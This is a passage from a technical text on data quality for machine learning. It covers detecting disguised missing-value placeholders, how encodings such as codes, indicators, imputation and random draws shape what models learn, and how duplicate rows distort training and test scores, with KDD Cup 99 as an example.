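Hua and Pei also planted placeholders in a table of 699 breast-cancer cases, in a column that runs from 1 to 10. When they overwrote random entries with 0, which is outside the range, the method ranked 0 first once it filled more than 6% of the rows. When they used 6, a legitimate value, the method succeeded once they had overwritten at least 8% of the rows. At that level, 82 rows held a 6, of which 56 were planted. The method marked 55 of the planted sixes as disguised, but also 20 of the 26 genuine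 ones. It is much better at identifying a suspicious value than at telling which entries are false.

Belen objected that φ is a sum, so one very common pair can dominate it. She demonstrated this with artificial census tables of 1,000 people that contained no placeholders. Children under six could not read and had no schooling, which makes them a poor sample of the population, so the method should not have reported their age group as the placeholder. It sometimes did when the group made up more than 20% of the table, and always did above 26%. Belen's alternative uses a chi-square test to check whether each pair of columns has the same distribution in the group as in the whole table. This raised the 26% threshold only to about 30%.

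The two methods named these values in the Pima table:

| Column | Hua and Pei | Belen | Impossible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 | 0 | none |
| Glucose | 91 | 100 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Skin fold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body mass index | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Family-history score | none | none | none |
| Age | 21 | 21 | none |

Hua and Pei's method found the impossible zeros in four of the five columns that contain them, while Belen's found them in two. Both missed the zeros in glucose, which are very rare, and both flagged values that are probably genuine. Hua and Pei suggest that 21 may have been a default age, but the table includes only women aged 21 and over, so it may just contain many young women. On this evidence, the method can produce a short list of suspect values, but a check of physical limits would have found the zeros in all five columns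 faster.

### When missingness depends on the label

The tests planted placeholders at random, as the method assumes. But a placeholder is most useful as a shortcut when it correlates with the label, and then the rows that contain it are not a random sample.

In the loan example, suppose that the lender's form had filled in a plausible income of 25,000 instead of −1, and ignore the few applicants who really earn that. Suppose also that 60% of defaulters and 40% of borrowers who repay rent their homes, whether or not they supplied an income. The table below applies Hua and Pei's φ to the outcome and housing columns, using all the rows that hold the placeholder. Its middle column gives the largest share of those rows that could form a group with the overall default rate of 16%.

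| Default rate with the placeholder | Share that can match the overall rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 71% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.12 |

With a default rate of 40%, as in the original example, 29% of the rows no longer fit a hidden random sample. But φ falls only slightly, because lift adjusts for how common each value is within the group. φ collapses when all borrowers with the placeholder value default, because all the pairs involving repayment disappear.

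A small drop in the score may still hide the placeholder, because the method reports the highest-scoring value in the column. A real mid-range income, whose earners default at close to the average rate, could easily score above 0.91. So the assumption weakens as the placeholder becomes more useful to a model, though more slowly than the idea of a random sample suggests. Leaving the label out of the comparison should help, since the dependence then affects the score only through related columns such as housing.

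A simpler check, which works best where this method is weakest, is to list the default rate for each common value in the column. If the rate is 40% at an income of exactly 25,000 but around 10% just above and below it, something other than income must be responsible. A trained model's predictions may show the same jump.

### FAHES and its error rates

Qahtan and colleagues thought no single test could find every kind of placeholder, so their tool, FAHES, runs several detectors and reports everything that any of them flags.

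Two of the detectors check how a value is written. One replaces each character with its type, so "Male" becomes one capital letter followed by three lowercase letters. It then merges similar patterns until fewer than five remain or it runs out of merging rules. It flags values whose pattern covers less than 1% of the column's distinct values. The other detector checks for repetition, as in the telephone number 5555555555.

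A third detector looks for numbers far from the rest. Such detectors usually estimate how densely the data fill each part of the range and flag values in sparse regions. This method can miss placeholders that repeat often enough to form a dense cluster, as the 35 zeros in the Pima blood-pressure column do. FAHES therefore removes all copies of the value it is testing, keeps the repeats of every other value, and measures the density that remains at that point. It does this with five levels of smoothing and keeps the most suspicious result.

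The last detector looks for plausible values and builds on Hua and Pei's idea. For each common value, it compares how strongly the other columns are associated in the rows containing that value and in the whole table. It averages where Hua and Pei summed, which should make it harder for one common pair to dominate. It also tries different sets of columns and keeps the best score.

The evaluation used 32 tables in which Qahtan and colleagues had marked the placeholders by hand. Precision is the share of flagged values that were placeholders, and recall is the share of placeholders that the system flagged. DiMaC is the software version of Hua and Pei's method.

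| Source of tables | Tables | FAHES precision | FAHES recall | DiMaC precision | DiMaC recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI repository | 4 | 38.4% | 95.2% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| US government | 10 | 48.4% | 97.8% | 24.2% | 64.4% |
| UK government | 3 | 38.5% | 87.0% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MIT data warehouse | 9 | 37.1% | 92.9% | 4.5% | 21.4% |
| State of Massachusetts | 6 | 52.2% | 72.5% | 23.5% | 38.8% |

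Roughly half to two-thirds of the values FAHES flagged were false alarms. That is acceptable if a person checks a short list, but not if a program blanks every flagged value. FAHES was also far faster than DiMaC, taking 0.04 seconds on the Pima table compared with DiMaC's 213 seconds.

The high recall comes mainly from placeholders that look odd. In the US government tables, the detectors that check how a value is written found 97.8% of the placeholders on their own. The detector for placeholders that look like plausible values had a recall between 21.4% and 68.9%, depending on the source. The labels used to measure recall are also questionable. Qahtan and colleagues give "Some College" as an example of a disguised value in a table of census records, but it is an ordinary census category for people who attended college without finishing a degree. Recall also doesn't count placeholders that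 the people labeling the tables failed to notice.

They consider values that are missing not at random "hard to impossible" to detect. This applies more to plausible placeholders, such as the lender's 25,000, than to odd ones. A lactate of −1 is detectable because lactate can't be negative, however strongly the placeholder's presence depends on the patient's condition.

### Detectors that use language models

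These error rates date from 2018, and the problem has had little attention since. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types of error and indicators of error in tables, and still describes disguised missing values as underexplored.

Language models can also help find placeholders, since their training text includes information about what columns usually mean. Cocoon, a system described in *Data Cleaning Using Large Language Models* (2024), gives a model the values in a column and prompts it to identify which ones mean that the value is missing. It then writes a database command that turns those values into blanks. This works well for entries such as "N/A", whose meaning is clear from the text. It should help less with 1 January, which is suspicious only because of how often it occurs.

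*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, describes a method for large tables that needs fewer labels from a language model. A program groups similar values, the language model labels one example from each group as right or wrong, and the program copies that label to the rest of the group. The language model also invents errors, such as an age of 999, and a small conventional model learns to detect errors from all these examples. However, an age of 999 is easy to detect, and training on such examples may do little to help the model find placeholders inside the normal range.

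A language model that scores well on public tables may do worse on private ones. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on repairing errors rather than finding placeholders. In one test, a table of films gave a range of years where a single year belonged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year in 91% of cases with real films, but in only 18% when invented titles and names replaced the real ones, although the candidate years were the same. The Pima zeros are also well known, so a language model that finds them may be remembering a discussion of the table.

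A lender or hospital can get a more relevant error rate by inserting placeholders into a copy of its own table and counting how many the detector finds. Some should be plausible values, and some should appear mostly in rows with one outcome, because these are the most likely to become shortcuts and random insertion leaves them out.

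## What models learn from placeholder values, and how to encode them

Once someone finds a placeholder code such as −1 or −999, the developers have to decide what to give the model instead. If they leave the code in the table, its effect depends on the type of model.

### How different models treat a code

A decision tree needs only one split to separate a placeholder code from the real values if the code is at the edge of the column's range, as in the hospital table. A code inside the normal range takes two splits, one on each side. Until the tree makes these splits, it groups the code with nearby values. If −999 stands for an unknown age, for example, the split "age above 40?" groups everyone of unknown age with people aged 40 or under.

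A linear model, with its single weight per column, cannot separate the code at all. Suppose that the known ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and that 5% of the entries hold −999. The mean of the whole column is

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × (−999) = −2.45

and its variance is the spread among the known ages plus the much larger spread that the code creates:

0.95 × 15² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (50 + 999)² ≈ 214 + 52,269 = 52,483

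The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 229. Standardising the column, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, puts the code at −4.35, age 20 at 0.10 and age 80 at 0.36. The 60 years between those ages span only 0.26 units, but would have spanned 4 if the developers had calculated the mean and standard deviation from the known ages alone.

Suppose also that the risk of some disease rises by half a percentage point with each year of age, so that it is 30 points higher at 80 than at 20. Let d be the number of points by which the risk of people with unknown ages exceeds that of everyone else. A straight line fitted by least squares then has the slope

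(214 × 0.5 − 49.8 × d) / 52,483 points per year.

If the missing ages have nothing to do with risk, d is 0 and the line's prediction for an 80-year-old is only 0.12 points higher than for a 20-year-old. If d is more than about 2.1, the slope is negative and the model assigns lower risks to older people. A code in one row out of 20 can therefore nearly erase the effect of age or reverse it.

A neural network can fit a nonlinear function, so it could learn separate responses to the code and to age. But to respond to age as strongly as it would without the code, it needs weights about 15 times as large on this column (229/15), which makes the code easier to learn. Methods that compare rows by distance have a similar problem, because people aged 20 and 80 are almost identical in this column and both are very different from anyone of unknown age.

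Recent benchmarks show how developers handle empty cells by default. In *TabArena* (2025), boosted trees and several foundation models handle them internally. Some neural networks receive the column mean and an indicator, an extra column that holds 1 where the value is missing and 0 elsewhere. Linear models receive the mean or median, and random forests (averages of many separately trained trees) receive 0. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, lets random forests handle empty cells internally too. For models that need complete columns, it fills each gap from the five most similar rows.

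Filling empty cells with 0 does little harm in a column of adult ages, but in a column that counts earlier loans it merges people who never borrowed with people whose history is unknown. None of these defaults changes −999 unless someone first replaces it with an empty cell, because the software treats it as an ordinary number.

### Reading the effect of a code from a curve

In most models, it is hard to see what a code has done. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, used a type of model that makes it visible. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

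g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability and g converts it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant β₀ sets the overall level, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount that feature j adds or subtracts. Because each curve depends on a single feature, anyone can plot it and read off the contribution of every value, including a code. Chen and colleagues used a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds the curves from many small boosted trees, so they can contain sudden jumps that a smooth curve would hide. The software shifts each curve so that its average over all patients is zero.

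One of their datasets recorded deaths from pneumonia. The heart-rate field was 0 for 91% of patients because the value was missing. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125 beats per minute, so staff had apparently written down only abnormal rates. The model's score was lowest at the code 0 (−0.04) and high for very slow and very fast heart rates, as a doctor would expect. In the normal range from 38 to 125, where there were no patients, the score was flat at +0.22.

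The model works as long as staff leave normal rates out. If the hospital bought monitors that record every heart rate, most patients now recorded as 0 would have values between 38 and 125. Their score would rise by 0.26, which multiplies their predicted odds of death by about 1.3, although their health had not changed. A held-out test could not have shown this, since the test rows also had no patients in that range. Earlier users of the data did not notice the problem. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make a similar mistake, because they too would fill the empty range from the extreme rates on either side.

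They corrected the curve by hand, lowering it between heart rates of 38 and 125 to about its level at zero, the code for a missing rate. This has much the same effect as replacing the zeros with random normal heart rates and retraining the model. Both methods rely on the assumption that the missing rates were normal. The data contained no recorded normal rates to check the edited curve against.

The second example comes from intensive care, where the P/F ratio measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Values around 1,000 are healthy. Doctors often skip the measurement if a patient seems to be breathing well. The ratio was missing for 60% of the patients, and somebody had filled the gaps with the mean of the measured values, 323.6. A real ratio of 323 indicates impaired lungs and a raised risk of death, but the model's risk curve dropped sharply at that point because most of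 the patients there were healthy people whose ratio nobody had measured.

This fault does harm even if recording habits don't change. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 gets the low risk score of the healthy majority. Overall accuracy hardly suffers, because the low score is right for the 60%. Editing the curve can't fix the problem, because a single point on it represents two groups with different risks. Chen and colleagues recommend using an impossible value such as −1 as the placeholder instead, which would at least keep the groups separate.

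### Finding harmful fills automatically

A table with hundreds of columns has too many curves to inspect by eye, so Chen and colleagues wrote a detector for such dips and spikes. Filling gaps with the mean leaves the mean of the column unchanged, so they knew where on each curve to look. To measure how sharply a curve bends, they used second differences. The curve is a series of steps. For three neighbouring steps of equal width h and heights a, b and c, the second difference is

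(a − 2b + c) / (2h²)

and the full formula also allows for unequal widths. On a steady slope the result is zero. For a dip with heights of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3 and steps 10 units wide, it is 1.4/200 = 0.007.

Curves built from trees always wobble a little, so the detector compares each second difference with those of all the other steps in all the curves. It uses an isolation forest, which identifies outliers as values that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of all steps counted as outliers. The detector flagged the fill as potentially harmful if the step containing the column's mean was an outlier.

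The detector flagged four of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data, including the P/F ratio and heart rate. The heart-rate spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed on the plot. The detector did not flag blood pressure, presumably because patients without a reading resembled those with an average one. It also flagged no columns without missing values. But nobody checked independently which of the four fills did any damage, and the 5% threshold fixes in advance how many steps will look unusual. The method also requires knowing which value was the fill. If the default is unknown, a developer could apply the same measure to every very common value in the column.

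### Why better estimates made it worse

Filling every gap with the same number ignores the patient's other measurements. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that use those measurements to estimate the missing value. MissForest trains a random forest to predict each incomplete column from the others and repeats this until the estimates settle. Nearest-neighbour imputation fills the gap with the average value from the most similar patients.

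Both methods gave the unmeasured patients P/F ratios that were too low. The true values were probably near 1,000, but the methods can learn only from patients whose ratio was measured, and doctors measured it mainly in those who looked ill. The filled-in values therefore scattered healthy people across the low part of the range. The false dip in predicted risk affected patients with a ratio near 323 when the mean was used, but the two more elaborate methods made the predicted risk too low for patients with ratios anywhere between 0 and 800. The error was also harder to see, since a curve that is too low over a wide range looks smoother than one with a sharp dip. In the curve for urea, a blood measurement, the same methods produced many small spikes.

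To make the effect visible, Chen and colleagues added a large number to every estimated value so that estimated and measured values no longer overlapped. The model then learned a separate curve for each group. They plotted the two curves together, and the one for estimated P/F ratios was far below the one for measured ratios. They describe adding this offset as a way to put a feature and its missingness indicator into a single column.

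### What a code's score reveals

The score of a code can also help explain why values are missing. If they are missing completely at random, the patients with the code are a random sample of all patients, so its score should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea and compared it with the standard method, Little's test. In simulations with 20% or 30% of ages missing at random, their test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets and Little's in 5.5% to 7%. But when the gaps depended on other columns, their test missed about one case in nine, while Little's detected them all. The new test measures whether the code helps predict the label, which is what matters for a shortcut, so it can fail to detect gaps that follow a pattern the model can't use.

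A model can learn a different score for each reason a value is missing. In US records of infant deaths from 2013, some fathers had declined to state their education, and the model gave their code a slightly raised risk. Another 10% of records came from areas that still used the 1989 birth certificate, which didn't ask the question, and the model gave their code a slightly below-average risk. This group was shrinking each year as areas adopted the new form, so its score would soon describe a different set of places. As with FICO's codes, recording both groups as blank would have hidden the difference between them.

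Values also go missing in groups. When Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive-care values were missing, the AUC was above 0.84 for seven of nine features, and about 0.99 for sodium. A missing bilirubin value strongly predicted a missing sodium value, which makes sense because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. So a developer who hides the gaps in one column may leave the same information in another.

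### The case for and against using missingness

A missing value can be useful evidence. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency department predicting serious brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. An injured patient may be unable to answer, so a missing answer is itself a sign of possible brain injury.

They distinguish two predictions that a model could aim for. One uses only the values that are present, and the other also uses the pattern of what is missing:

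- without the pattern: P(Y | observed values)
- with the pattern: P(Y | observed values, which values are missing)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a brain injury, and that 50 of the injured and 50 of the other 900 cannot say which medications they take. If nothing else is known about a patient whose answer is missing, a model that ignores the missing answer predicts the overall injury rate of 10%. A model that uses it predicts 50%, because half of the 100 patients without an answer are injured. A doctor would want the second prediction. But if the hospital starts to receive medication lists directly from pharmacies, and a list is missing only when a computer fails, the correct prediction for a patient without a list is 10%, and a prediction of 50% is a false alarm.

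Catoire and colleagues show that, given enough data, a model can learn a prediction that uses the pattern of missing values, whatever the reason they are missing. A prediction that ignores the pattern may be impossible to learn if values are missing not at random. In the example, the hospital knows about blood thinners only for patients who could speak, and the drugs may be related to injury differently in patients who could not. The prediction that depends on recording habits is therefore often easier to learn.

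Using missingness can improve predictions substantially. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) trained neural networks that read intensive-care records hour by hour, with and without a missingness indicator for each measurement. The table gives the AUC on the test patients.

| Prediction | Test patients | Without indicators | With indicators |
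|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same hospital system | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Stay shorter or longer than three days | Same hospital system | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any point in the stay | Another hospital | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | Another hospital | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The third row is the best evidence that missingness can carry over from one hospital to another. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors in both places presumably order similar tests when they suspect it. However, the models in the first three rows were given data from the whole hospital stay before making a prediction. That data could include tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis, and predictions based on those tests would come too late to serve as an early warning.

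For the hourly predictions, the model had only what staff had recorded so far, and the advantage disappeared. With the indicators, it detected some cases earlier but also raised more false alarms. The difference of 0.009 is small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result is better evidence that the indicators did not help than that they did harm. The networks without indicators also received zeros in place of missing values, and may have learned to recognise those zeros. If so, the table understates how much missingness contributes.

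The benefit also varied between patients. For length of stay, the indicators raised the AUC from 0.707 to 0.862 among patients aged 35 or under, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 among those aged between 55 and 65. Singh and colleagues also describe the 2019 competition that supplied their sepsis data, in which the organisers kept a third hospital's records hidden from all competitors. Scores dropped substantially on those records, and the models with the most elaborate missingness features lost more than those with simple indicators or none.

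A more recent project did the opposite and tried to hide missingness from its model. In *ITU-DESC*, Kavaklı and Tek (2026) built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. Missing values in the score's predictors were associated with later dementia, so the model could have used them. But the gaps partly reflected how the study's assessment centres worked, and a clinic that used the score would collect its measurements differently. Kavaklı and Tek call this use of missingness a shortcut, and they also removed laboratory quality flags and assessment-centre timestamps from the data for the same reason.

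As with the missing lactate test, the better choice depends on where the model will run. A score that many clinics will use has to work on data from clinics it wasn't trained on, just as the competitors' models had to work on data from the hidden hospital.

### Encodings that reveal or hide a gap

The table shows what a model receives under different encodings of the same ages as before (mean 50, standard deviation 15). In every row except the first and the one for empty cells, the developers standardised the column using only the known ages.

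| Encoding | Age 35 | Unknown age | Age 65 | Can the model recognise the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −999, then standardised | 0.16 | −4.35 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | Often, because the same value keeps recurring |
| Mean plus indicator | −1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| Empty cell, handled by the model | 35 | empty | 65 | Yes |
| Estimate from other columns | −1 | such as 0.7 | 1 | Sometimes |
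| Random draw from the known ages | −1 | such as −0.3 | 1 | Not from this column |
| Code added after standardising | −1 | −10 | 1 | Yes |

When boosted trees accept empty cells, the training algorithm tries sending the rows with missing values to each side of every possible split and keeps the choice that gives the lower loss. This is convenient and often accurate, but it acts as a built-in indicator of missing values. A developer who leaves cells empty therefore lets the model use missingness, perhaps without realising it.

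Filling with the mean doesn't reliably hide the gaps either. Catoire and colleagues review mathematical results showing that a flexible model can reach the best possible predictions after almost any fixed method of filling, given enough data and gaps that keep arising in the same way. With a constant fill, the model does this by learning to recognise the filled value, as the model with the dip at 323.6 did. A linear model cannot pick out a value in the middle of a column, so the mean hides more for linear models. These results apply in the limit of unlimited data from one source, so they don't help in choosing between encodings when recording habits may change.

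An explicit indicator is visible to everyone, and developers can remove it or test it separately. It also solves the linear model's problem with age, because one weight can fit the known ages and the other can account for the difference between people of known and unknown age. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation study of medical prediction models, found that indicators slightly improved predictions when values were missing not at random, and did no harm under the other two mechanisms. But they could do harm if the gaps in the training data depended on the outcome and the model later ran on complete records, as would happen if a hospital trained a model on patchy old records and then made every field compulsory.

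Indicators also affect how easily a developer can adapt a model to new conditions. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) considers changes in clerical practice that alter how often values are missing while patients' health stays the same. If the data include indicators, such a change is a covariate shift, meaning that some kinds of rows become more or less common but each kind keeps its relation to the label. Standard corrections exist for covariate shift. Without indicators, these corrections do not apply, because a recorded 0 may be a real zero or a gap. Even with indicators, this reasoning fails if the meaning of a gap changes, as it did in the loan example.

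A model can also be trained to avoid gaps. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) penalizes a model during training for relying on features that are often missing. A tree might learn to use the lactate level only for patients in whom doctors nearly always measure it. According to the paper, this too can fail when recording habits change, since the tree relies on a pattern in who gets the test, and the method will probably do worse than indicators when the gaps are informative.

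### Random draws

Kavaklı and Tek wanted an encoding that a model could not recognise. They filled each gap with a value drawn at random from the known values in the same column of the training data. Real and filled entries then have the same distribution, so no threshold can separate them. They decided against MissForest and similar methods partly because estimates based on other columns can reintroduce the recording pattern.

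The drawback of random draws is that the filled values carry no information about the person. If a share m of the entries is missing for reasons unrelated to age or risk, random draws multiply the slope of a straight-line model by 1 − m. With 5% of ages missing, the true 30-point difference between ages 20 and 80 shrinks to 28.5, which is far better than the 0.12 points left by the code −999. With 60% missing, it shrinks to 12. In the P/F data, random draws would probably have caused the same problem as the two elaborate methods, because they too would have scattered healthy patients across the measured range.

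Filling gaps with random draws also makes no sense where an empty field means "does not apply". Kavaklı and Tek dropped the year-of-diagnosis columns because filling them would have assigned diagnosis years to people who never had the disease. For parents' age at death, where a gap generally meant the parent was still alive, they used a code below the range of real ages.

Chance affects which features look useful after such a fill. Kavaklı and Tek therefore repeated their feature selection with ten sets of random draws and kept the 38 features chosen at least eight times. On 50,041 held-out people, the final model had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.841 for the strongest existing score. A model can thus compete with established ones without direct information about which values are missing. But because the researchers treated missing values the same way for every score, the comparison does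 not show how much the random draws reduced accuracy. The held-out people also came from the same study, so the test could not confirm that the model would do better in ordinary clinics.

### Training with values removed at random

If developers remove values at random during training, the model gets practice with gaps that have nothing to do with the label. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, give a simple version for neural networks:

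1. Scale each column using its real values.
2. In about half of the training batches, pick some columns at random and overwrite them with a code outside the normal range.
3. Train the network to predict the label as usual.
4. When a value is missing in use, insert the same code.

Chance alone decides which values disappear, so the code carries no information about the label. The best prediction for a row with the code is then the prediction from the remaining columns:

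P(Y | code, other columns) = P(Y | other columns)

The code has to be outside the range of real values so that the network can distinguish removed values from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues recommend −1 for a column scaled from 0 to 1. They suggest 10 or −10 for a standardised column with no natural limits, and the next unused number for a categorical column. Because the code goes in after scaling, it does not squeeze the real values together as −999 did.

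Gaps that were already in the training data may be informative, so Nguyen and colleagues give them a second code. In a test on predicting Alzheimer's disease, they used −10 for values that were missing in the original data and 10 for those they had removed. Whoever runs the model can then choose the code that matches why a value is missing. In the loan example, −10 would stand for an applicant without proof of income and 10 for a record damaged by the software failure, if the lender could tell the two apart.

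For the Alzheimer's test, Nguyen and colleagues removed one input at a time and averaged the results over ten random splits. In the vast majority of cases, the network trained with their method beat one that filled gaps with the mean or most common value. It also usually beat a version that used the mean as its code, which is evidence that the choice of code matters. But the method protects only against gaps that arise by chance. A network can still learn a shortcut from the code for gaps in the original data, and they leave changes in the data to future work. They also expect less benefit for small models or small datasets.

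Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, went further and tested what happens when the amount of missing data changes between training and use. Their method, also for neural networks, adds up three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on the training rows, and the second is the same loss with a random 20% of the values hidden. The third applies when the network is at least 95% confident about the original row, and it penalises the network for making a different prediction when values are hidden.

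The experiments used ten public datasets with values removed artificially. The table gives the average AUC when whether a value was missing depended on other, observed columns. SAINT is an earlier neural network with its own way of representing missing values.

| Method | No gaps in training or test | No gaps in training, 30% in test | 15% in training, 30% in test | 30% in training, none in test |
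|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, gaps filled with 0 | 0.720 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
| Random forest | 0.882 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.848 |
| XGBoost | 0.912 | 0.753 | 0.863 | 0.897 |
| CatBoost | 0.898 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.887 |
| SAINT | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.887 |
| MIRRAMS | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.898 |

XGBoost's score fell from 0.912 to 0.753 when the test data had missing values but the training data had none. XGBoost accepts missing values, but without examples in training it could not learn which side of each split to send them to. With 15% of values missing in training, it scored 0.863 on the same kind of test. Including some missing values in the training data therefore recovered most of the loss, and MIRRAMS added about 0.01 more.

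Lee and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed the others, but its lead over XGBoost was often small. In one setting, with 15% of values missing in training and none in the test, XGBoost was slightly ahead. Some of the weaker methods may also have been poorly set up. On census data about income, the plain neural network had an AUC of 0.512 with no values missing, which is barely better than guessing, while XGBoost had 0.928.

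A more important limit here is that these experiments mainly changed how many values were missing. The software used the features and randomly chosen weights, but not the label, to select which values to remove, so the gaps could predict the label only weakly and indirectly. The experiments do not include a code that strongly predicts the label in training and then stops doing so, as happened to the lender. An earlier study, *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023), changed the mechanism itself, from random gaps to gaps that depended on other columns, and the reverse. Its method came 39% closer to the best possible predictions than the next best method in one direction and 24% closer in the other, but on simulated data.

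### Choosing for a real table

The reason for each missing value is worth keeping in the source data, whatever the encoding, even if the model never sees it. Developers also need to replace placeholder codes with empty cells before they calculate means or standard deviations.

The 2022 simulation study recommends handling missing values during validation as the finished model will handle them in use. For instance, if the hospital plans to make the lactate test compulsory, it should validate the model only on patients who had the test. Few hospitals will have a representative set of such patients, because until now doctors have chosen whom to test.

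A hospital can still estimate how much its model gains from knowing which values are missing by training it twice, once with indicators and once with random draws in every incomplete column. If the difference in AUC is close to the 0.012 that Singh and colleagues found for deaths, the hospital loses little by hiding the gaps, and a new ordering rule will do less damage. If it is closer to the 0.077 for length of stay, the indicators are harder to give up, and the hospital should ask the laboratory and the wards to announce any change in when staff order the test.

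## Duplicate rows in training and test data

Duplicate rows cause two problems, and a table can have either one without the other. Copies within the training set give one case more influence over the model than other cases have. When copies of a row are in both the training and test sets, the model can score well on those test rows just by memorizing their labels.

### Copies within the training set

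The average loss counts rows, so a case that appears k times counts k times. If a table has m distinct cases and case i appears cᵢ times, the training algorithm minimises

L(f) = [c₁ · ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + cₘ · ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ)] / (c₁ + … + cₘ)

Fifty copies of a row therefore have the same effect on the loss as one row with a weight of 50.

Suppose a table covers 50 people, five of whom (10%) have a disease, and a faulty merge makes one of those five appear 50 times. The table now has 49 + 50 = 99 rows, of which 4 + 50 = 54 (54.5%) are positive. A model that makes the same forecast for everyone minimizes its log loss on this table by predicting 54.5%. On the 50 distinct people, that forecast has a log loss of 0.770, compared with 0.325 for a forecast of 10%.

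The duplicate rows also make the table seem to hold more evidence than it does. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. With 49 people appearing once and one person appearing 50 times, that gives 99² / (49 × 1² + 50²), or about 3.8 people.

If the model has useful features, the copies mainly worsen forecasts for people who resemble the copied person. Suppose ten of the 50 people are over 70, and two of those ten have the disease, including the copied person. The copies raise the rate among the over-70s from 2 in 10 to 51 in 59, or 86%, while the rate among younger people stays at 3 in 40. A flexible model may instead fit the copied person separately and leave the other forecasts almost unchanged. The copies also defeat some safeguards against memorising individuals. For example, a decision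 tree that must have at least 20 rows in each final group could not normally create a group for one person, but it can when that person has 50 rows.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gives a formula that separates the effect of the copies from the rest of the average:

average over all rows = (1 − d) · (average over distinct cases) + d · (average over extra copies)

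Here d is the share of rows that are extra copies. In the example, d is 49/99, and 0.505 × 10% + 0.495 × 100% again gives 54.5%. The formula also applies to test scores, so copies within the test set can distort the result even if none occur in training. One remedy is to keep a single copy of each case. Another is to keep all c copies of a case and give each a weight of 1/c, which retains the small differences between near-copies. Allamanis notes that such variations may help make a model more robust.

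### Repeated attacks in KDD Cup 99

KDD Cup 99 is a table of simulated network connections that researchers have long used to test intrusion detectors. Each row has 41 features and a label that marks the connection as normal or as a particular attack. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), removed all repeated records from the training file and from the test file:

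| Records | Original | Distinct | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

Attacks make up 80% of the original training rows but only 24% of the distinct ones. Much of the repetition comes from attacks that flood a computer with connections. Attempts to gain administrator access are usually more harmful, but they produce few records and so have little influence on the average loss.

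Overall, removing duplicates shrank the training file by 78% and the test file by 75%. These figures count repeats within each file, not overlap between the two. But Tavallaee and colleagues found that many papers had drawn both their training and test rows from the original training file. The average distinct attack appears 15 times in that file, so copies could easily end up in both the training and test sets of those papers.

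Duplicate rows in a test set can also lower a score. A support vector machine classified only 65.0% of the original test records correctly, largely because it misclassified one record that appeared many times. It was the only one of seven methods to score higher on a new test set in which each record appeared once.

Repetition explains only part of why KDD Cup 99 is so easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained each of the seven methods on three random samples of 50,000 records. All 21 models correctly classified the same 98.0% of records in the training file and 86.6% in the test file. Among distinct records, the shares were still 93.8% and 83.4%. The team therefore built a replacement dataset, NSL-KDD, by removing duplicates and favouring records that some models had misclassified. A lower score on NSL-KDD reflects both changes, not just the removal of duplicates. In its dataset catalogue,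 fkie-cad advises using NSL-KDD with reservations, if at all, partly because of its age.

### Copies on both sides of a split

Now consider a random 80/20 split of a table in which a record appears c times. If one copy is in the test set, each of the other c − 1 copies has a chance of about 0.2 of being there too. The chance that at least one is in the training set is therefore about

1 − 0.2^(c−1)

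To see how duplicate rows affect a test score, suppose each distinct case has a label chosen by a coin flip, and all its copies share that label. No model can predict new cases better than chance, but a model that looks up each test row among the training rows will be right whenever it finds a copy and half the time otherwise.

| Copies of every record | Test rows with a copy in training | Score of the lookup model |
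|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

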